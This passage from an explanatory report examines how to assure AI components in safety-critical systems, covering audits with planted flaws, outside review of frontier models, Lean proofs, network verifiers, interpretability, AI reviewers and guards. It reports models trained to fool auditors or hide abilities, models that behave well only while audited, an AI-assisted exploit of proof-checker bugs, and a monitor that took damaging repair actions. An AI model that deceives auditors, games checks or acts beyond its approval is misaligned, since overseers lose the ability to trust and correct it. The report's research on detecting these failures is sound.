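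These figures can't be compared directly with the runway target, because the 7% is the chance that the network has a serious flaw, while the target of 10⁻⁵ is how often it may fail. The audit can still help show that the network meets the target, because statistical testing needs a prior confidence, which a clean report raises. Suppose a "serious flaw" means anything that pushes the camera's error rate above 1 in a million. Before the audit, the assessor is 80% confident that there is no such flaw, and the conservative formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 356,500 failure-free landings for 99% confidence in the runway target. A clean report raises the assessor's confidence to 93% and lowers the requirement to about 222,800 landings, over 130,000 fewer, provided the 70% is right.

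### Why the detection rate may be wrong

The 70% would have to come from a trial, and small trials give imprecise estimates. If auditors find 14 of 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which puts the chance of a remaining flaw between about 4% and 12%.

A larger trial would narrow this range, but it couldn't show that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted flaws may be easier to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside it. Taylor and colleagues see reasons for error in both directions. Their red team deliberately trained models to fool the auditors, which may make them harder to catch than models that develop a flaw by accident. But a model that hides an ability behind a password may be easier to expose than one that hides it for its own reasons.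 If auditors find real flaws only half as often as planted ones, the 7% becomes 14%.

Planted flaws are also limited to those the organisers have thought of. For the runway camera, they might train a copy of the network on footage with a wet taxiway labelled as the runway, then give the copy to the auditors. A high detection rate would be good evidence that the auditors can find confusions between runways and taxiways, but weak evidence that they can find a fault nobody has thought of. Inspection used to offer some protection against such faults, because a person reading code can notice something odd without looking for it.

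The way a trial is set up can spoil its result. Before starting theirs, Liu and Yang discovered that their query tool's error messages revealed the software layer containing the planted flaw, and they had to change the tool. Auditors who know they are in a trial may also search harder than usual. An organiser can avoid this by adding flawed components to ordinary work without warning, but someone must then ensure that the flawed runway network never reaches an aircraft.

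A detection rate also applies to the real review only if the auditors work under the same conditions. Taylor's team had 160 person-hours for five models. A team with a week, less access or a client it doesn't want to upset may find far fewer problems. A language model may also recognise that it is being audited and behave well until the audit is over.

### Outside review of frontier AI

Frontier AI developers now publish reports on the risks of their own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published reviews of some of these reports. The reviewers mostly challenge a report's argument. They can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but they need to see the underlying material or run their own tests to catch false or incomplete evidence.

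Government institutes run their own tests. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release in 2026, AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, AISI had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. A week is fast enough to influence decisions, but it leaves little time to look for hidden behaviour, which Taylor's team failed to find in 160 person-hours.

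AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill, and it lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with relaxed safeguards. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

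Later that month, the American government wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

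### The case for and against more access

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and each additional organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. Training data may include personal information or trade secrets. A thorough review also takes time, and a competitor may release its own model first. Governments may also restrict access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which would make developers careful about sending later models abroad.

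Reviewers can also have accidents. AISI has published an incident report about unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent during one of AISI's cyber tests. On 1 October, it described recent security improvements to its evaluations and the work that remained.

The critics mainly reply that a developer who controls reviewers' access also controls what they can find. According to CEPA, governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on secret assessments by the United States. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argue that talking to a model is not enough for a rigorous audit.

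The planted-flaw trials support the critics on some kinds of access more than others. Reviewers who could see the training data or train the model found things that conversation had missed. Access to the weights has made less difference so far, and the weights are also what developers have most reason to protect. One possible compromise is therefore for reviewers to work on the developer's computers, where they could search the training data and run training experiments without removing any data or weights. The developer would still have to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers would have to check that they were examining the model the developer meant to release.

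British MPs want some of this settled by law. In September, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence, and one of its suggested questions was whether they should "decide for themselves" if a model needs independent safety testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

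A legal right of access would have prevented a simple refusal like the one in September. It would be harder to enforce against a foreign company, and the committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Even with access, reviewers may not be good at finding flaws.

Companies can also hire outside auditors without waiting for a law. But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to embarrass it, while adversarial review depends on reviewers having an incentive to find flaws. A government could partly correct this by choosing the auditors itself, or by occasionally sending them a model with a known flaw and publishing how many found it.

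## Tools that read for the reviewer

Auditors with full access to a neural network still can't read it, so they need software to examine it for them. A reviewer who receives a million lines of machine-written code has much the same problem. Some of this software checks or constructs mathematical proofs, some tries to interpret a network's internal activity, and some consists of AI models that read the evidence and report problems. Whichever kind reviewers use, they still have to read some material themselves and take some things on trust.

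### The aviation rule for trusting a tool

Aviation has had a rule for this since 2011, when RTCA published DO-330 alongside DO-178C. If a tool replaces or automates a check that DO-178C requires, and nobody checks the tool's output, the developer has to qualify it, which means showing that it is good enough for that use. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5. It depends on the level of the aircraft software and on what an error in the tool could do:

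| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the developer has dropped other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault in the one check that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is about as demanding as level A. At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do and tests it against that description in the setting where engineers will use it. A program that measures structural coverage usually belongs in the bottom row. If it counts wrongly, the tests look more thorough than they are, but people have still reviewed the code. The same program moves up a row if the developer uses its results to justify skipping some of that review.

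All of this assumes that somebody can state what the tool is supposed to do, which is easy for a proof checker but hard for an AI model that looks for anything suspicious.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file can contain a statement and its proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. An AI can produce the proof by any method, because the kernel rejects a step that breaks the rules. The reviewer still has to check the statement, the definitions of its terms, and the list of axioms, which the proof assumes without proving.

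Suppose an AI writes the reverser software, together with a proof that the valve opens only if both switches are closed and the pilot has pulled the lever. The reviewer reads only that statement, and the kernel checks the proof. If the code had the mistyped "or", the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The proof would not catch the one-wheel landing problem, because the statement repeats the flaw in the specification.

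Two proofs from 2026 are far larger than anything a safety reviewer is likely to receive. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a team of Claude agents put a version of his argument into Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The people on the team wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem.

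The agents checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and sometimes made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the error by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If both had missed it, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel should have rejected every attempt.

Anthropic's team then recompiled the whole proof and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran a tool called comparator. According to Lean's description, the user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, and comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement and replays the proof through the kernel. Finally, a second checker called nanoda, which other programmers wrote in a different language, also accepted the proof.

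Even a one-line theorem statement needs care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be discovered, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous. A version that covered only exponents divisible by 4 would be true and have a fairly short proof, because Fermat settled the case of fourth powers. The kernel would accept it, and only a reader could notice that it was the wrong theorem.

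The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof ran to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, so they also found problems that human readers had missed or left uncorrected.

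To be sure what the Lean version proves, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. That would take about 120 person-hours at the median inspection rate that Porter and colleagues measured at Lucent. At the same rate, one person would need more than 450 years to read all 43.1 million lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but it is weaker evidence that they don't let too much onto it.

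Sometimes the Lean code proves something else. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

### Faults in the checker

The kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof.

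According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Comparator offered no protection against the kernel bug. Independent checkers are therefore a better defence against accidents than against someone who searches each of them for a weakness, and AI makes that search easier. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the first fix came one hour after the bug report, but the false proof had been public for three days by then.

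Faults outside the kernel can also produce a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. It used an operation that cuts a small piece out of a text. When the starting position was enormous, Lean's logical definition of the operation gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole original. The proof combined these results into a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The problem was visible in the proof's list of axioms, which included the standard three and a fourth that makes Lean trust the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the standard three, so it could not have relied on this trick.

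Most of these problems have a remedy that inspection lacked, because anyone can recheck every old proof once the developers fix the kernel. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also includes confirming that the build contains the file with the main theorem, since the build can't detect errors in a file it leaves out.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so a program can prove things about it. A person chooses a range of inputs and a rule for the output, and the program, called a verifier, tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the rule. The verifier works out how high and how low each unit's output can go, one layer at a time, because it cannot test infinitely many inputs individually.

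Suppose a tiny network turns one sensor reading, x, into a steering correction, y, in degrees. It has two units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

first unit = max(0, x)

second unit = max(0, 2x − 2)

y = first unit − second unit

The reading is always between 0 and 2, and the correction must stay within 1.5 degrees either way. Over that range, each unit's output is also between 0 and 2. If the verifier uses only these output ranges, y could be anywhere from 0 − 2 = −2 to 2 − 0 = 2, so it cannot yet rule out a violation. These bounds are too loose because they combine values that never occur together. The first unit outputs 2 only when x is 2, and the second unit then outputs 2 as well.

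The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit gives 0, so y equals x and lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both units are on, so y = x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. The correction therefore cannot exceed 1 degree for any reading in the range, including untested ones.

Larger networks are much harder to verify because each extra unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most combinations at once, and split the range only where they have to.

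The collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu became the standard early test. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks with 300 such units each. They proved, for example, that one network gives no instruction to turn when the other aircraft is far away. They also found an encounter in which a network broke a rule about when to continue a weak left turn. Some of their proofs took more than a day, while newer verifiers settle most of the same questions in seconds.

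The annual VNN-COMP competition compares these programs. In 2024, eight teams entered, the organisers set 12 regular and 8 extended groups of problems, and a verifier called α,β-CROWN won. Problems in the competition have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but the problems for VGG-16 only concern how slight changes to one or more pixels of a particular photograph affect its answer.

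Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition's organisers can spot a false report that a rule holds, but only if another verifier finds an input that breaks it. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks with known violations that the usual search methods miss, and found bugs in established verifiers. Some verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard used this difference to find inputs that broke a rule that a verifier had supposedly proved.

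None of this helps much with the runway camera. People could write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write a formal specification of "runway" in terms of pixels. A verifier could prove that brightening every pixel of one photograph by up to 1% moves the estimated position by less than two metres. But if the original estimate was 20 metres out, the proof would guarantee only that it stayed roughly 20 metres out. The proof also wouldn't cover a photograph taken at the same airport an hour later in the rain.

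Proposals known as "Guaranteed Safe AI" aim for much broader proofs about how an AI system behaves in the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative. For now, formal verification suits components whose inputs people can name, and can also rule out some instability in other components.

### Looking inside the network

If nobody can specify what a runway looks like in pixels, reviewers can try to find out which features of an image the network uses. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's answers from its internal activity. The simplest methods colour the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. A reviewer who saw the edges of the runway coloured might conclude that the camera network had learned to use the right features.

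Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested such pictures by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the pictures showed what the network had learned, they should then have changed substantially. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture, because they mostly picked out edges in the photograph. Such a method might have highlighted the runway's edges even if the network had learned nothing.

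Newer methods look for patterns of activity that represent concepts, then test them by changing the activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity associated with Texas in the steps leading to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a coloured picture because the explanation correctly predicted the effect of a change.

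The same study shows why the model's own account is a poor substitute. When the model added two-digit numbers, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Such explanations are still partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the computation in a more readable copy of the network, and according to a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, this copy gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases. An auditor can still learn a good deal if one of these explanations reveals a hidden objective. But the dependability approach that Bloomfield and Rushby describe requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and a safety case can't assume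 that explanations for the remaining prompts would have been reassuring. In the planted-flaw trials, access to a network's internals helped some auditors and distracted others.

Developers have used interpretability as supporting evidence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and its system card reports that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. That result bears on whether ordinary test scores can be trusted. But no published safety case appears to depend mainly on such evidence. For the runway camera, an explanation could suggest what to test next, such as reflections if the network seemed to respond to them, but it could not support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

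### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read code, data and safety arguments much as a human reviewer would, without needing a formal rule first. It can also miss faults and report ones that aren't there. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measures both error rates for a system in which a model from one company audits work produced by a model from another.

For general code, Dong used 110 short programs that passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones, along with 150 that passed both. The auditor saw the specification, the visible tests and the program. The faults were harder than average, since the visible tests had already removed the obvious ones. Dong also tested scientific code, tables of scientific data with planted errors, and results with made-up numbers:

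| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, twenty readings by three families of model | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific data, four readings | 46.4% | 2.9% |
| Made-up scientific results, four readings | 92% | 16% |

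The auditor that scored 87.7% also objected to more than two-thirds of the sound programs. Most of the other high scores come with many false alarms too.

About one in ten of the programs that passed the visible tests was faulty. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 of these programs eight times each. It flags 30 of the 100 faulty programs and 144 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 17% of its flags are correct. Of the 826 programs it clears, 70 are faulty, so an all-clear reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 8.5%.

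The rates also depend heavily on the instructions and on what counts as a flag. When one added sentence told the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of the 56 faulty programs on a single reading, up from 10. Another model flagged 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the sound ones when only serious findings counted, and 59.1% and 34.0% when any finding counted. A reviewer therefore needs to know the instructions and the definition of a flag to interpret a detection rate.

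Many of the misses came from incomplete specifications. The first three model families all missed the same 57 faulty programs, and in 44 of these, according to two AI raters, the specification did not settle what the right answer was. Human auditors have the same difficulty, since they can't check a program against an undecided requirement either.

Ordinary software did better than the models at some of this work but missed other errors that the models caught. A program that compared each reported number with its source flagged all 49 results where the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 where the same wrong number appeared in all three. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In the data tables, the auditor missed every case of duplicated rows and every case where Dong had shuffled the values in one column, but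 it noticed that the average radius of a set of atoms was physically impossible. The auditor alone flagged 46% of the faulty tables, a conventional checking program flagged 66%, and the two together flagged 80%.

Apparent false alarms also need investigation. The auditor flagged 12 of the 74 results that Dong had meant to be sound. Eight of those flags identified real defects in the test material, and the other four were mistakes. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have overstated the auditor's error rate.

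Other studies that Dong cites report a similarly wide range of results. In a 2025 study, no model found more than 21.1% of serious errors in scientific manuscripts. In a 2026 study, models found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical analyses but also objected to between 17% and 50% of the correct analyses.

### Grading safety arguments

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so it is easy to see why people want help with safety arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to review four published assurance cases, which are safety cases or similar arguments about security. The models produced 960 reviews in total.

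The models agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict, even though each rated the arguments as moderately sound on average. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. A reviewer who consulted only one model could not have known how much its rating depended on the choice of model.

The models found real problems, such as a claim about a painkiller pump that had no supporting evidence. But one model also wrongly reported that another claim had no evidence, apparently because two claims had the same label. All four sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or that concerned documents they hadn't been given.

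Yu and colleagues could not give detection or false-alarm rates because nobody had established which flaws the arguments contained. Instead, a human assessor scored the reviews for usefulness and accuracy. Newer models probably do better, but the study gives no basis for estimating how much. AI review of safety arguments therefore lacks measured error rates, as human review does, and a trial with planted flaws could measure both together.

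### Monitors that failed without warning

An AI reviewer is useful only if it runs. The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had automated tests, monitors and several layers of AI review because its operator could not read the code. One agent wrote each change and another reviewed it. The operator could also order wider audits by agents that had not seen the earlier discussion, and consult models from three companies on difficult decisions.

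"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had failures recreated to confirm that the tests caught them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns, the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

Even so, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure, which looked the same as a clean result. Like the backup monitors that never confirmed a usable backup and the pass rate that left out missing checks, it reassured her with little evidence. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. A false alarm that would have taken a few minutes of a human reviewer's time did real damage because the monitor could act on it.

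The agents that built the platform and those that reviewed each change came from the same family of models, so they may also have shared blind spots. The study covers one operator and one platform, so it cannot show how common such failures are. It does suggest some simple precautions. A monitor can report that it ran, along with what it found, a report can list the checks that produced no result, and a person can approve repairs before they start.

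### When the tool is wrong

A tool can report a fault that isn't there or miss one that is. False alarms are usually easier to deal with because people can check each one. If a verifier produces an input that supposedly breaks a rule, engineers can run the network on it. If an AI reviewer objects to a line of code, somebody can read that line or write a test for it. These checks take time, though, and enough false alarms will make people stop looking.

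A mistaken all-clear is harder to detect, and the tools differ most here:

| Tool | What the reviewer still has to read | How a mistaken all-clear might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement, its definitions and the axioms | Somebody reruns the proof on a corrected or different checker |
| Network verifier | The range of inputs and the rule | Another verifier, or a search, finds an input that breaks the rule |
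| Interpretability | The explanation and the results of interventions | The network does something that the explanation does not predict |
| AI reviewer | Its findings, and evidence that it ran | Another reviewer, a test or an accident exposes the fault |

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the whole proof is available, so users don't have to trust its author and can recheck old results if someone later finds a flaw in the checker. An AI reviewer that finds no problems leaves nothing comparable to check. It may write an explanation of why the code is sound, but a human reviewer would have to read the code to find out whether the explanation was right.

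The logic of DO-330 suggests how far a developer could rely on each tool. A proof checker has a precise task, so the developer can specify and test it, although the false Collatz proof shows that the tests must include hostile ones. A developer can add an AI reviewer to the existing checks without qualifying it, because all the required work is still done. If the AI reviewer replaces human review, somebody has to write down which faults it will find. One sentence of instructions substantially changed Dong's figures, so any such statement would have to specify the model, the instructions and the kind of code, and the developer would have to repeat the measurements whenever the supplier changed the model.

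## Guards and combined evidence

An error that every test, auditor and tool has missed does no harm if another part of the system stops it in time. Engineers can therefore put a guard around a learned component they don't fully trust and make a strong claim about the pair. They can also combine several kinds of evidence about the component, none of which would be enough alone. Both methods lose most of their benefit if the guard and the component, or the different kinds of evidence, fail for the same reason.

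### Eight ways to arrange a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system that uses AI into two parts. The perception part turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, such as where the road and the other cars are. The action part uses that picture to decide what to do. Ordinary software can often check the action part, because people can write rules such as "leave enough room to stop". But the check is only as good as the picture it works from. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs:

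| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI perception and AI actions, with no guard | No | Everything depends on the AI |
| The same, plus a conventional backup that does not use the AI's picture | Yes | People can read and test the backup |
| A conventional check on actions that uses the AI's picture | No | The check may be flawless and the picture wrong |
| Both the conventional backup and the check on actions | Yes | The backup provides the assurance, and the check means it has to act less often |
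| A check on actions that uses a second AI's picture | No | Neither picture is assured, and nothing compares them |
| Two different AI perception systems that build one picture together, plus a check on actions | Weakly | The systems may make different mistakes, but nobody can show how often |
| The same, plus a conventional backup | Yes | The backup provides the assurance and rarely has to act |
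| The same, with several backups for different conditions | Yes | Each backup suits its conditions, provided an assured detector picks the right one |

Every design that engineers can fully assure has a backup that works without AI. The more elaborate designs exist because simple backups are crude. Suppose a self-driving car's main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A backup that detects only an obstruction will slam on the brakes. A second, more cautious AI system could change lanes earlier, so that the backup doesn't have to act. Similarly, nuclear plants have a limitation system that steps in before the shutdown system has to. The final safety claim doesn't depend on the limitation system, but it saves the operator many expensive shutdowns.

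### The perception problem

A guard that needs a neural network to detect things has the same weakness as the system it protects. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown, so it never worked out where she was heading. Even a perfectly written check on the car's actions would have lacked a prediction of her path to compare with the car's.

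Bloomfield and Rushby accept that two perception systems with different sensors and training data are generally more reliable together than one alone. They doubt that anyone can show how much more reliable, because some situations are hard for any system. For example, probably no developer had trained a network on what happened in San Francisco, where an ordinary car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the person several yards.

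### What shared failures cost

Suppose a learned component and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. But suppose 5% of the component's failures come from conditions that also blind the guard, such as fog in front of two cameras. Those conditions alone make both fail on 0.05 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in 20,000. The other 95% of the component's failures add only about one in a million, so making the guard ten times better in clear weather would hardly change the rate at which both fail.

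Engineers call this 5% a beta factor. To estimate it, they have to watch the component fail and count how often the guard fails with it. The last two columns show how much they would have to observe, with the guard working every time, to be 95% confident that the share is no higher than stated:

| Share of the component's failures that also defeat the guard | Both fail | Component failures to observe | Demands this would take |
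|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 299 | about 299,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 | 59 | about 59,000 |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 | 14 | about 14,000 |

Engineers can therefore rule out a large overlap but not a small one, and a small one is enough to invalidate multiplying the failure rates. Ruling out overlap is harder for more reliable components because they produce fewer failures to examine. If the component fails once in 100,000 demands, observing 59 failures takes about 5.9 million demands.

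Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, examined a way around the problem, which is to back up a complex component with a simple guard. A guard with no faults cannot fail along with the component, however difficult the conditions, so all engineers need to know about the guard is how likely it is to be free of faults. Suppose they are 99% sure that it is, and the component fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the component did, the chance of both failing on a given demand is 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000.

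"Perfect" is a demanding standard because it covers the guard's sensors and the rule it applies, as well as its program. A guard with a correct program but a wrong map is not perfect. Engineers have to examine the guard very closely to be 99% sure it is perfect, so this route still needs human inspection, though of a much smaller program.

### A guard for the runway camera

The conventional program that compares the camera network's position estimate with satellite navigation and an airport map is a guard of this kind. If the two positions differ by too much, it can command the autopilot to climb away and try again. Fog and low sun degrade the camera's images but don't affect the satellite signal, so most of the network's large errors should be independent of the guard's.

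The map is a weak point, because a guard that relies on the same survey as the network's training labels will repeat any mistake in that survey. To catch an error as small as 20 metres, engineers have to set a tight limit, and the satellite position will then sometimes set off a false alarm. If that happens once in 1,000 landings, and the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000, crews will abandon 100 good landings for every dangerous error the network makes. The guard must also act while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away.

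A second camera network might catch the smaller errors, but then the guard would have the perception problem too. If the guard missed 5% of the 1,000 to 10,000 dangerous errors expected over the life of an airliner type, 50 to 500 would get through.

The pilot is the remaining safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. Pilots can also misread a situation and stick to their mistake. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine after the other failed, although several instruments showed which engine was faulty, and 47 people died. A pilot looking at a wet taxiway in low sun may make the same mistake as the camera.

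### Safety without a claim about the AI

Some systems need no claim about the AI. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider a plant with a separate safety system, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become dangerous. If an AI controls such a plant badly, the safety system stops the plant. The owner loses production, but the plant stays safe, so Winther and Fredriksen regard the AI's mistakes as a reliability problem.

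They would also keep the old controller. A monitor checks the plant's condition many times a second or a minute, depending on the plant, and decides whether the AI or the old controller should run the next cycle. The developer has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system. This argument doesn't depend on what is inside the AI, so it would still hold if the AI kept learning in service, whereas an acceptance test would become invalid.

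Without a separate safety system, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the plant safe, and the developer must support three claims:

1. The monitor hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can recover from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old controller from doing so.

Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that this depends on how fast things can go wrong. A large tank that heats up over several minutes leaves time to switch, but a car that swerves may not.

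Frequent interventions can also turn the reliability problem back into a safety problem. Suppose a safety system fails once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, it will fail about once in 10,000 years. If an erratic AI causes ten demands a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. The safety case therefore still needs some evidence about how often the AI misbehaves.

The argument is least convincing for driving. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and simple rules could prevent collisions, and that a cable in the road could keep cars in lane. Installing the cable would mean rebuilding the roads. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. Sometimes it is easier to change the job, for example by giving a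 driverless shuttle bus its own track. Winther and Fredriksen offer principles and simplified examples but no trial results. Their approach clearly suits plants where ordinary instruments can measure the limits of safe operation, which is not the case for the runway camera's 20-metre error.

### Two kinds of evidence at Sizewell B

Where a guard isn't enough to show that a system is safe, reviewers have to combine evidence about the component itself. British nuclear regulators have done this with conventional software for decades. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, calls for production excellence and independent confidence-building. For production excellence, the developer shows that the work, including tests of every function, followed good standards from specification to commissioning. For independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier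 examines the finished software, how it was made and the tests, preferably by different methods. If that team finds many faults, the inspector should also doubt the production process.

The best-known example is the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor from the 1990s, which had to respond to every fault considered in the station's design. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, the regulator required reviews of documents and code, analysis of the code, tracing from requirements to implementation, and proof that the installed program matched its source. Engineers also ran the system on a test rig that fed it randomly generated sequences of plant conditions.

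As part of the code analysis, engineers used a tool called MALPAS to check the program against a mathematical specification. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) notes that this kind of analysis works only on code that runs in sequence without interruption, so it could not have covered every possible fault.

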